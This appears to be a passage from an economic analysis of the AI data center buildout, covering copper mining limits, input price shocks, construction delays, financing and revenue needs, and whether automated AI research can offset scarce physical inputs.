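Over a longer period, a fast-growing economy would have to mine poorer deposits. Binder estimated how much this would slow the fully automated economy he models. By his rule, halving the metal content of the ore doubles the rock a mine must process, and so the equipment it needs, per tonne of metal. For copper, this gives roughly the following.

| Size of the economy | Copper in the poorest ore mined | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
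|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

Binder concludes that copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much mining equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. This lowers the maximum growth rate by about 0.02 a year, from 0.79 to 0.77, which adds about eight days to each doubling. The effect is small because mining makes up roughly 4% of the supply chain for investment, and a rapidly growing economy mostly needs iron. He thinks even 0.02 is too high, since people would use less of whatever became expensive.

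The estimate covers only the first tenfold expansion, which takes less than four years at one doubling a year. By then, people would have mined over 5 billion tonnes of copper, close to the estimated total of 5–6 billion. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper atoms are mostly locked inside ordinary minerals, and extracting them could take 100–1,000 times as much energy. Growth beyond that point would depend on replacing most copper with aluminum.

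A commenter on Binder's work raised the harder case of gold and silver. He calculated that extracting today's output of both from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, and pointed out that electronics needs gold. But electronics could use gold that has already been mined. People have mined over 200,000 tonnes, mostly for jewelry and bars, while electronics uses less than 300 tonnes a year. If that use doubled every year, the stock would last about nine years. Silver is more difficult because industry uses more than half of the yearly supply, much of it in solar panels, although copper can replace some of it there.

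None of this shows how quickly mines could open in the next decade. Binder's calculation includes the equipment a mine needs, with average delays of at most two years, but not the time it takes to get permission. It also applies to an economy that already has the right number of mines. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, so duplicating everything made from it would take about 35 years at today's rate of 23 million tonnes a year. An automated economy wouldn't need to duplicate every old building, but it would still need many times today's mining capacity before it could double every year.

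The AI buildout could skip most copper exploration because known reserves contain 980 million tonnes, more than people have mined in all of history. Robots might also build a mine in less than the usual 2.3 years. The remaining wait would be for environmental studies, permits and lawsuits, and a country with large copper reserves would have to agree to many new mines at once.

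## Whether higher input prices have slowed the buildout

Shortages of memory, transformers, electricians and copper have all raised the cost of data centers. Companies have mostly paid the higher prices and kept building, because most inputs from slow sectors are a small part of the total cost. Large increases in the price of chips or borrowing are harder to absorb, and companies have not been able to get some inputs faster at any price.

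### Doubling and tripling prices

The one-gigawatt data center described earlier costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. The table shows how much that total rises if one input doubles or triples in price and nothing else changes. It converts up-front costs into yearly payments at Epoch AI's rates. On-site construction wages are 6% of the up-front cost, as in Abilene. The shares for equipment, memory and processors come from Bernstein's breakdown in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which predates most of the rise in memory prices.

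| Input | Yearly cost | Rise in total if price doubles | Rise in total if price triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | 7% | 14% |
| Construction labor | $0.3 billion | 3% | 7% |
| Generators, transformers and backup power supplies | $0.7 billion | 9% | 17% |
| All three together | $1.6 billion | 19% | 38% |
| Memory | $0.3 billion | 4% | 8% |
| Processors, including their memory | $3.6 billion | 42% | 84% |

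A project that expected to earn 20% more than its costs would still break even if electricity, construction labor and electrical equipment all doubled in price. It would lose money if all three tripled, or if processors alone doubled in price.

Owners may also be able to charge more. GPU rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That increase would more than cover a doubling in the price of all three slow inputs, though owners wouldn't get the higher rent on capacity already rented out on long contracts.

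The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt American data center should be willing to pay at least double the usual price of power to open a year sooner, because a year's delay costs it over $500 million. Epoch AI's figures lead to a similar estimate. Electricity for 100 megawatts costs about $59 million a year, so doubling the price for 15 years is equivalent to paying an extra $505 million today, at an interest rate of 8%.

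A single price increase delays growth but doesn't lower its rate. Doubling the cost of construction labor and electrical equipment adds 21% to the up-front cost of a data center, so a company whose budget grows by 70% a year would reach any given amount of capacity about four months late. But if costs rose by 21% every year, the capacity that budget could buy would grow by 40% a year instead of 70%.

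### Memory and processors

In the table, memory affects costs almost as little as construction labor does, but its price has risen much more. If all of a data center's memory cost 4.5 times as much, in line with the price increase in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the data center's up-front cost would rise by $4.7 billion and its yearly cost by 13%.

The effect would be larger if chip sellers added their usual markup. Bernstein puts Nvidia's gross margin at about 70%. To keep that margin, a seller would have to charge $3.33 more for every extra dollar it spent on memory. Applying that markup to all the memory in the data center would raise the yearly cost by 44%, enough to make some buyers reconsider.

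Buyers have already accepted a large increase in the cost of a gigawatt. Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects data centers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Bernstein put the previous generation at $35 billion. Nvidia still sold about $20 billion of Vera Rubin products in one quarter. But customers are buying computing, and the new chips do more of it per watt, so the cost of a given amount of computing may have fallen.

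Competition also limits what Nvidia can charge. Cloud companies can design their own processors and pay a manufacturer to make them. Bernstein estimates that the lower margins on such chips would let a company buy almost 19% more racks with the same money.

### Construction costs since 2020

The average cost of a data center building and its basic systems rose 39%, from $7.7 million per megawatt in 2020 to $10.7 million in 2025, according to figures from the property firm JLL in Archdesk's *2026 Global AI Data Center Construction* (2026). American consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same period, so more than half of the increase may have been ordinary inflation. JLL forecast a further 6% rise in 2026, to $11.3 million, which would add about $0.7 billion to the cost of a one-gigawatt data center, or 2% of the total including servers.

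Other measures rose faster, but they reflect changes in design as well as higher prices. Tolomia cites figures from the data firm ConstructConnect showing the average cost per square foot jumped from $534 to $960 in the year to November 2025. AI servers need more power and cooling per square foot, so that figure would have risen even if component prices had not changed. Archdesk estimates that cooling costs about $1.8 million per megawatt in an air-cooled hall and $4.5–5.2 million in a liquid-cooled one.

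Transformers are a clearer case of a shortage raising prices. Large ones cost 77% more in 2025 than in 2019, according to the research firm Wood Mackenzie. If they now make up 5% of a data center's cost, the price increase accounts for about 2% of the total.

The most extreme example is Oracle's campus in Saline Township, Michigan. Its developer, Related Digital, estimated the cost at $7 billion in 2025 and announced $16 billion of financing in April 2026, without explaining the difference. Even construction inflation of 15% a year couldn't account for a gap that large in that time. The developer may have changed the design, left costs out of the first estimate, or borrowed for things that the estimate didn't cover. Investors still bought $14 billion of bonds tied to the project.

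### Projects that opened late

Many data centers have missed their planned opening dates. Archdesk cites the research firm Sightline Climate, which found that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was delayed and that developers quietly postponed another 10%. Sightline counted about 16 gigawatts due in 2026, but only about 5 gigawatts were under construction early in the year. It expected 30–50% of the 16 gigawatts to be late, though the share may be higher because most data centers take more than a year to build.

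Late projects reduce growth less than these percentages suggest. Suppose developers plan to add twice as much capacity each year as the year before, and 40% of it always arrives a year late. Each year's additions are then 60% of that year's plan plus 40% of the previous year's plan, which was half as large. The total is 80% of that year's plan, so additions still double every year but run about four months behind schedule.

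Growth slows when the late share rises. If the late share rose from 36% to 50% in one year, additions would grow by 66% instead of 100%. Additions would then catch up if the late share stopped rising.

Plans are also a poor measure of what the industry could have built. When the utility AEP Ohio imposed stricter requirements on data center applicants in 2025, its queue fell from 30 gigawatts to 13, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. Some of the capacity that is behind schedule elsewhere may have been as speculative as the capacity that left AEP Ohio's queue.

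Data center capacity under construction is better evidence, since building requires money and workers. In the main North American markets, it fell from 6,350 megawatts at the end of 2024 to 5,994 a year later, the first decline since 2020. The property firm CBRE blamed slow permits, zoning and power supply. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) suggests watching for this combination of rising spending and flat construction as an early sign of supply limits.

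But CBRE counts only the main markets and misses much of the AI buildout. BloombergNEF found 15.9 gigawatts under construction across the United States, so developers may have moved elsewhere. Total capacity in the main markets also grew by 36% during 2025, and finishing buildings quickly reduces the amount still under construction.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less. It projected that Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee, would grow from no computing capacity in February 2025 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July 2026. The site was still the world's largest in November.

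These build times are approximate. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from satellite images and permits, then usually assumes a building starts operating 150 days after workers finish the roof. It allows longer if the images show missing power or cooling equipment, but it could miss other delays. Projects this large get priority from suppliers, so smaller ones probably take longer to get the same equipment. Archdesk cites an estimate that a typical large data center now takes 18–24 months, up from about 12 before the shortages.

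Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten months, according to Epoch AI. At these rates, computing capacity at the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so computing per watt rises about 43% a year. This is close to the 40% yearly improvement in energy efficiency that Epoch AI reports for AI hardware.

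The known plans suggest slower growth after Colossus 2. In June 2026, Epoch AI's list showed no larger site until October 2027. The largest listed was Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Going from Colossus 2's 1.1 million to 3.7 million in 18 months means doubling about every ten months. The list will miss some unannounced sites, but few of those could open by January 2028 unless work starts soon.

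### Total capacity

The size of the largest data center can keep rising even if the industry adds the same total capacity each year. For example, an industry that adds 10 gigawatts a year could build twenty half-gigawatt sites in the first year, ten one-gigawatt sites in the second, and five two-gigawatt sites in the third. The record size would double each year. At the end of 2025, the world's largest AI data center had only about 3% of all operating AI computing capacity.

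Total AI computing capacity has grown about as fast as the record. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research, puts its growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The table's world figures for 2023 and 2024 are rough estimates, calculated backward from the 2025 figures using reported growth rates.

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Doubling time |
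|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide, in H100-equivalents | 2 million | 7 million | 20 million | 7 months |
| Power of all AI data centers | 8 GW | 15 GW | 30 GW | About a year |
| OpenAI's power capacity | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | 7 months |
| Largest site, in H100-equivalents | | 100,000 | 470,000 | 7 months |

Power is the better measure of demand on slow sectors, because a more efficient chip doesn't need more electricians or a bigger grid connection. The total power of all AI data centers has grown more slowly than that of the largest site. It has also grown more slowly than OpenAI's capacity, because OpenAI's share of the total has risen.

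OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started with 20% and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. They could then grow only about as fast as the whole industry.

Electricity use by all data centers combined has grown much more slowly, from about 270 terawatt-hours in 2020 to 485 in 2025, according to IEA estimates reproduced by Our World in Data. That is 12% a year, or a doubling every six years. Until recently, AI was too small a part of the total to raise it much.

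### Whether the buildout would have been faster

None of these figures measure how much the industry would have built without the shortages. Shortages can slow an industry that is still growing fast, but a late building may not have slowed this one if there were no chips to put inside.

Chips seem to have been scarcer than buildings in 2025, when shortages of packaging and memory limited chip production. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installing its hardware took about three months, and by late 2025 it took weeks. CoreWeave is only one company, but if powered buildings had been the main shortage, installation should have taken longer. If chips were the scarcer input, more transformers would have added little computing capacity that year.

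Rental prices give a rough idea of the total shortfall. If a 10% higher rent makes customers want about 10% less capacity, then when rents rose by 30%, customers would have wanted about 30% more capacity at the old price than the industry could supply. An industry that triples its capacity every year takes about three months to grow by that much. If customers respond twice as strongly to price, the shortfall is larger, and growing by that amount takes about six months. But even an industry without slow inputs might fall a few months behind a sudden jump in demand like the one in early 2026.

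Spending plans are a weak guide to how much capacity gets built. Analysts' average forecast for 2026 AI capital spending rose by half, from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). This happened during a severe memory shortage, so high prices clearly didn't deter buyers. If higher memory prices added 12% to the cost of each data center, the July forecast would still pay for about a third more capacity than the January forecast. If chip sellers also added their full markup, it would pay for only about 7% more.

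### What money couldn't buy

A new 50-megawatt data center has to wait about eight years for a grid connection in London and ten in Amsterdam, according to JLL estimates relayed by Archdesk. Developers can avoid the wait by buying land that already has power, which in London costs up to 8.8 times as much as land in less popular parts of Britain. But such a purchase only transfers an existing connection to a new owner, so it doesn't increase the number of data centers the grid can supply.

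Anthropic got computing capacity in a similar way, without waiting for a new building. In 2026 it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The deal added nothing to the world's total, because xAI lost the use of the chips it rented out.

Higher spending on power equipment has raised some manufacturers' output much faster than others'. Conor Sen, in a Bloomberg column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, reports that in one quarter GE Vernova's orders grew by 71% from a year earlier, while Caterpillar's sales of power generation equipment grew by 48%. Caterpillar's customers were therefore getting far more equipment than before. GE Vernova plans to raise its turbine output by only about 10% a year, so most of its new customers will have to wait.

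The shortages of memory and processor wafers were similar. Buyers could get more by paying more, but their spending couldn't increase total output much within a year.

### Cash flow and borrowing

Capital spending at the largest cloud companies has grown much faster than the cash they earn. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew by about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while operating cash flow (the cash a business generates before investment) grew by about 23% a year. If both trends continued, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

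That forecast was roughly right, since the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon was well below zero in the third quarter. Microsoft's free cash flow would not turn negative until 2028 on Epoch AI's trend.

If the same growth rates continued, spending would be 38% higher than operating cash flow a year after overtaking it, and investors or cash reserves would have to supply 28% of the money. After two years, spending would be 91% higher and they would have to supply 48%. The five companies expected to spend about $750 billion in 2026. If this grew by 70% a year, they would need about $1 trillion beyond their operating cash flow in 2028.

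So far investors have been willing to fund the buildout. By June 2026 the five companies had raised $255 billion that year by selling shares and bonds, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. The companies are also leasing more data centers, which lets other firms borrow to build them (FactSet, 2026). In August, an Epoch AI case study concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's growth.

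Higher interest rates would hurt the buildout more than most increases in construction costs. If the cost of capital rose from 8% to 10%, a one-gigawatt data center would cost about 6% more a year, nearly as much as if electricity doubled in price. The buildout could itself push rates up by adding to inflation. Sen reports that computer software and accessories, whose prices depend partly on memory costs, make up little more than 1% of one US price index but accounted for about 18% of its average monthly increase in early 2026.

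Lenders have lost heavily before by assuming growth would continue. Electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown by 7% a year for two decades when the Washington Public Power Supply System started building five nuclear plants. Demand then fell far short of the forecast. In 1983 the agency announced it couldn't repay $2.25 billion of bonds, and it finished only one plant. Today's cloud companies are much safer borrowers because they have large profits from other businesses, but those profits won't cover their spending if it keeps growing by 70% a year.

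### Sales and the remaining doublings

A data center that costs $38 billion up front needs $8.5 billion of yearly revenue to cover its costs, or about $22 a year for every $100 invested. At that ratio, $730 billion of AI investment in 2026 would need about $160 billion of additional yearly revenue.

AI revenue is growing fast enough to make that conceivable. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year, up 123%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). These figures can't simply be added together, because when an AI company rents computing from a cloud company, the same money can count as sales for both.

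Some earlier comparisons were much more pessimistic. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* put direct AI revenue at $50–100 billion a year and cited a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needed $600 billion. Anthropic's growth has made the lower end of the revenue range out of date, but the revenue the industry needs keeps rising with investment.

The table projects forward from Epoch AI's estimate that worldwide AI investment would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. It assumes that this investment grows 70% a year and that the rest of the economy doesn't grow.

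| Year | AI investment | Compared with US GDP | Compared with world output | New yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | 3% | Almost 1% | $0.2 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.7 trillion | 5% | 1.5% | $0.4 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.9 trillion | 9% | 2.5% | $0.6 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.9 trillion | 15% | 4% | $1.1 trillion |
| 2030 | $8.4 trillion | 25% | 7% | $1.9 trillion |

The last column shows the revenue that each year's new investment requires, excluding the revenue needed for earlier data centers that are still running.

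Total US investment, including homes, roads and factories, is normally about a fifth of GDP. AI investment would reach that amount after 2.7 more doublings, or about three and a half years at this pace. Part of the money goes to other countries, so AI spending can also be compared with world output. It could double about four and a half times before reaching a fifth of that. Investors would probably stop well before then unless AI sales had grown enormously.

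AI's direct share of the American economy is smaller than the table suggests. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, puts AI-related investment inside the country at 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Starting from 0.8% instead of 3% would leave room for about two more doublings. But the cloud companies must also pay for their foreign data centers, so the 0.8% figure understates how much money they need.

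Sales on the scale shown in the table would require AI to do a large part of the economy's work, or to make the economy much bigger. Epoch AI similarly argues that the leading AI companies can't keep quadrupling their computing capacity once they use most of the world's supply, unless AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

The loop could also grow by making more of its own equipment, so that each gigawatt required less outside money. Replacing Nvidia's chips with cheaper ones would give a one-time gain. Getting 19% more racks for the same money is about a quarter of a doubling. With spending flat, the gigawatts added each year could keep doubling only if the cost per gigawatt halved each time, and Foxconn's figures suggest that this cost is rising. Computing capacity would still grow for some years, because companies would keep adding chips and each new generation would provide more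 computing for the same money.

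## How far automated research can economize on scarce inputs

An industry can also grow faster than a slow input if it needs less of that input per unit of output. If engineers doubled the computing that each gigawatt supports, a data center could do twice as much without another turbine, electrician or grid connection. AI may help more with this than with construction, because much of the work of improving chips and training methods is done on a computer.

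### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill, describes three ways AI could speed up its own growth. In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train and run AI models. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so existing factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, as in Binder's automated economy. The time lags and odds in the table are Forethought's.

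| Loop | Main time lag | Effect on scarce inputs | Odds that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | Less of everything, including chips, for the same AI work | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to change production and make the new chips | Less power, wiring and cooling for the same computing, and perhaps fewer wafers | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | More machines, minerals, crews and permits | 80% |

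A loop accelerates if doubling research or other inputs more than doubles output, because the next doubling then takes less time. Forethought roughly estimates a 75% chance that the first two loops together would accelerate and a 90% chance that all three would, assuming full automation and setting aside human obstacles such as regulation. All three together are the most likely to accelerate, but they also depend most on slow sectors.

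AI companies can develop software much faster than power plants can be connected to the grid. The median US power plant waited 55 months for a grid connection in 2023, and an AI company could train 18 new models one after another in that time.

### Current rates of improvement

Computing per watt on leading AI chips has grown about 40% a year, doubling about every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). That estimate predates Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The growth of the largest data centers implies a similar rate of 43% a year, while rough figures for all AI chips and their power between 2023 and 2025 imply about 60%.

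The computing a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It rose little until mid-2024, then about doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. They usually measure how much less computing is needed each year to reach the same performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a gain of 2–6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds gains of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but calls the method quite unreliable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a gain of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5–7.5.

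Some of this progress may itself depend on more computing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines a reported 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small models, the paper could account for less than a 100-fold gain. At larger scale, most of the gain it could explain came from two changes that save more computing as models grow. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. In the paper's experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as the required performance rose.

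Gundlach and colleagues trained only small models, so their results for large ones are extrapolations. But if the extrapolations are right, a shortage of chips or power would also slow algorithmic progress, because companies couldn't train the larger models in which new methods save the most compute.

### Growth with a slow power supply

Suppose the power available to AI grows by 20% a year and computing per watt by 40%. Computing then grows by

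1.20 × 1.40 − 1 = 68% a year

Power doubles every 3.8 years, but computing doubles every 16 months. Better algorithms also increase the work that a given amount of computing can do. Effective computing is the amount of computing multiplied by this algorithmic gain, or the amount the old methods would need to do the same work.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Effective computing per year | Doubling time | Increase after five years |
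|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 times | 16 months | 13 times |
| 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 9 months | 100 times |
| 2.5 times | 4.2 times | 6 months | 1,300 times |
| 10 times | 17 times | 3 months | 1.3 million times |

Even with no growth in power, effective computing would grow 3.5-fold a year if algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year. This is a strong argument that AI's abilities could keep growing quickly while construction slowed. It doesn't show that construction could speed up, since a data center that does more work per watt still has the same capacity in gigawatts.

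The calculation also assumes that power is the only scarce input. Suppose memory output grows by 15% a year, the pace SK Hynix plans for its wafer capacity, and engineers reduce the memory needed per unit of computing by 10% a year. Computing can then grow by only 28% a year (1.15/0.90), however efficiently the chips use electricity. Better algorithms could still raise effective computing, but some of them need more memory. For example, AI models that handle longer texts contributed to the 2026 memory shortage.

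### When the loops strengthen one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors that reinforce one another. For example, better chips speed up software research, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns.

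An invented case with two sectors shows how this works. When software improves by 1%, software researchers make 0.8% more progress a year. When chips improve by 1%, chip researchers make 0.7% more. Each sector would need at least 1% more progress to keep up its percentage growth rate, so on its own each would slow down. Now suppose a 1% improvement in either sector also adds 0.3% to progress in the other. Growth accelerates if the product of these two cross-effects is greater than the product of the two shortfalls:

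0.3 × 0.3 > (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.7)

The left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.06, so the two sectors accelerate together. If each cross-effect were only 0.2, the left side would be 0.04 and growth would slow. With more sectors, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the full matrix of effects is above 1.

In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5% of the work in other sectors. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, the point at which its equations give infinite output. This suggests that a singularity may require surprisingly little automation in the rest of the economy.

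They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The ceiling formula helps explain why. In the earlier example, with σ at 0.3 and 5% of tasks left to people, the ceiling was 72-fold. If AI then takes over half of those tasks, the ceiling rises to 194-fold. Growth can continue as long as the ceiling keeps rising ahead of output.

Automated research can ease a bottleneck when the bottleneck is a task AI can learn, but it can't remove the limits set by a fixed number of lithography machines or a county's zoning vote.

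Higher output also leads to less additional research when hardware is scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the condition in which 1% more output leads to 1% more new computing capacity a year. Higher output would add little to research if the extra money mostly raised hardware prices, as happened in the memory shortage of 2026.

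### Diminishing returns to software research

The software loop avoids this problem if it can accelerate on the chips that companies already have. Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, tests this by holding computing and human staff fixed. Progress then accelerates only if AI keeps learning more research tasks and also needs less and less computing for the ones it has learned. If those computing needs didn't fall, companies would have to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

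AI seems to be learning tasks fast enough for the loop. Since 2023, the length of the software and research tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. He attributes only 46% of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to more computing, but even without the part due to computing, his central estimate is over three times the rate the loop needs.

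Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Using continuous growth rates, the test is

efficiency growth ÷ research staff growth = 0.92/0.86 ≈ 1.07

Each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the factor of 2 that the feedback loop needs. The plausible range for the ratio is 0.45–2.52, which includes both clear failure and rapid acceleration. Progress accelerates in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Whether it accelerates depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. Progress accelerates in none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

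AI may also speed up only part of the research. Suppose two processes each use half the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would reduce total computing by 45%, and even eliminating its computing entirely would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such unevenness to cause growth spurts that fade. They add that AI could become excellent at improving algorithms without improving as much at other work. Faster software progress of that kind might do little to help people design a better turbine or wire a building.

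### Experiments and physical limits

Tadepalli's calculation covers the computing that runs automated researchers, but not the computing they would need for experiments and for training new models, which could also become bottlenecks. Experiments already take up most research computing, about 90% at OpenAI in 2024 according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

If every promising idea needs a large experiment, ten times as many ideas won't help much without more chips. But automated researchers might choose their experiments better or learn more from small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to measure how well research labor can replace experimental computing, and it was inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues' findings about scale favor the more pessimistic view, since small experiments would miss much of the benefit of methods that work best in large models.

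Chip researchers also have to test new manufacturing methods on physical equipment, and experienced ones pass on much of their knowledge in person. For these reasons, Forethought expects AI to automate chip research later than software. The returns have been high, however, with each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research leading to about five doublings of computing per dollar. Those inputs included laboratories and equipment, so the return on desk work alone must be lower.

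Physical limits are unlikely to stop efficiency gains soon. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about 100-fold with the current approach, and about a million-fold before reaching Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. At 40% a year, a 100-fold gain would take about 14 years, or less than a year and a half if automated research made progress ten times as fast. After that, the industry would need a new approach. Forethought estimates that software could improve about a trillion-fold, though this figure is very uncertain.

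### How much AI has sped up research so far

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The index combines results from many tests of AI's abilities. Reports from engineers at AI companies suggest that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. The gain per point seems to be rising, so the acceleration could become self-sustaining in the near future.

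The best score on the index rises by 14 points a year, so even a 9% gain per point would make AI research more than three times as productive each year. Yet according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, with no sign that the pace has doubled. Engineers may be overestimating how much AI helps them, or a shortage of computing for experiments may be canceling much of the gain. Research may also be getting harder about as fast as AI makes researchers more productive.

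Outsiders can't yet tell which explanation is right. AI companies use different measures of research acceleration, and they publish little about how much of their computing goes to automated research. Anthropic has rated how far AI has automated 378 categories of its research but has published only the totals, not the categories or their individual ratings.

### Whether research has eased a shortage

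More efficient chips have already saved a great deal of power. AI data centers used 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Assuming chip efficiency improved by 40% a year, the same computing would have needed about 59 gigawatts with chips only as efficient as those at the end of 2023. People did most of the research behind the newer chips, so these savings are better evidence for the value of efficiency than of automated research.

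The savings from better software and hardware haven't ended the power shortage, because demand has grown faster. Ostrovsky attributes that growth to larger models and the customers they attract.

No physical shortage has clearly eased because of automated research. Chip packaging became less scarce in 2025 because TSMC expanded its factories. Memory makers are still waiting for cleanrooms, and gas turbines are sold out years ahead. Better software has let AI companies do more with their chips and power, but they have used the savings to train larger models and serve more customers, and they continue to order more chips and power.
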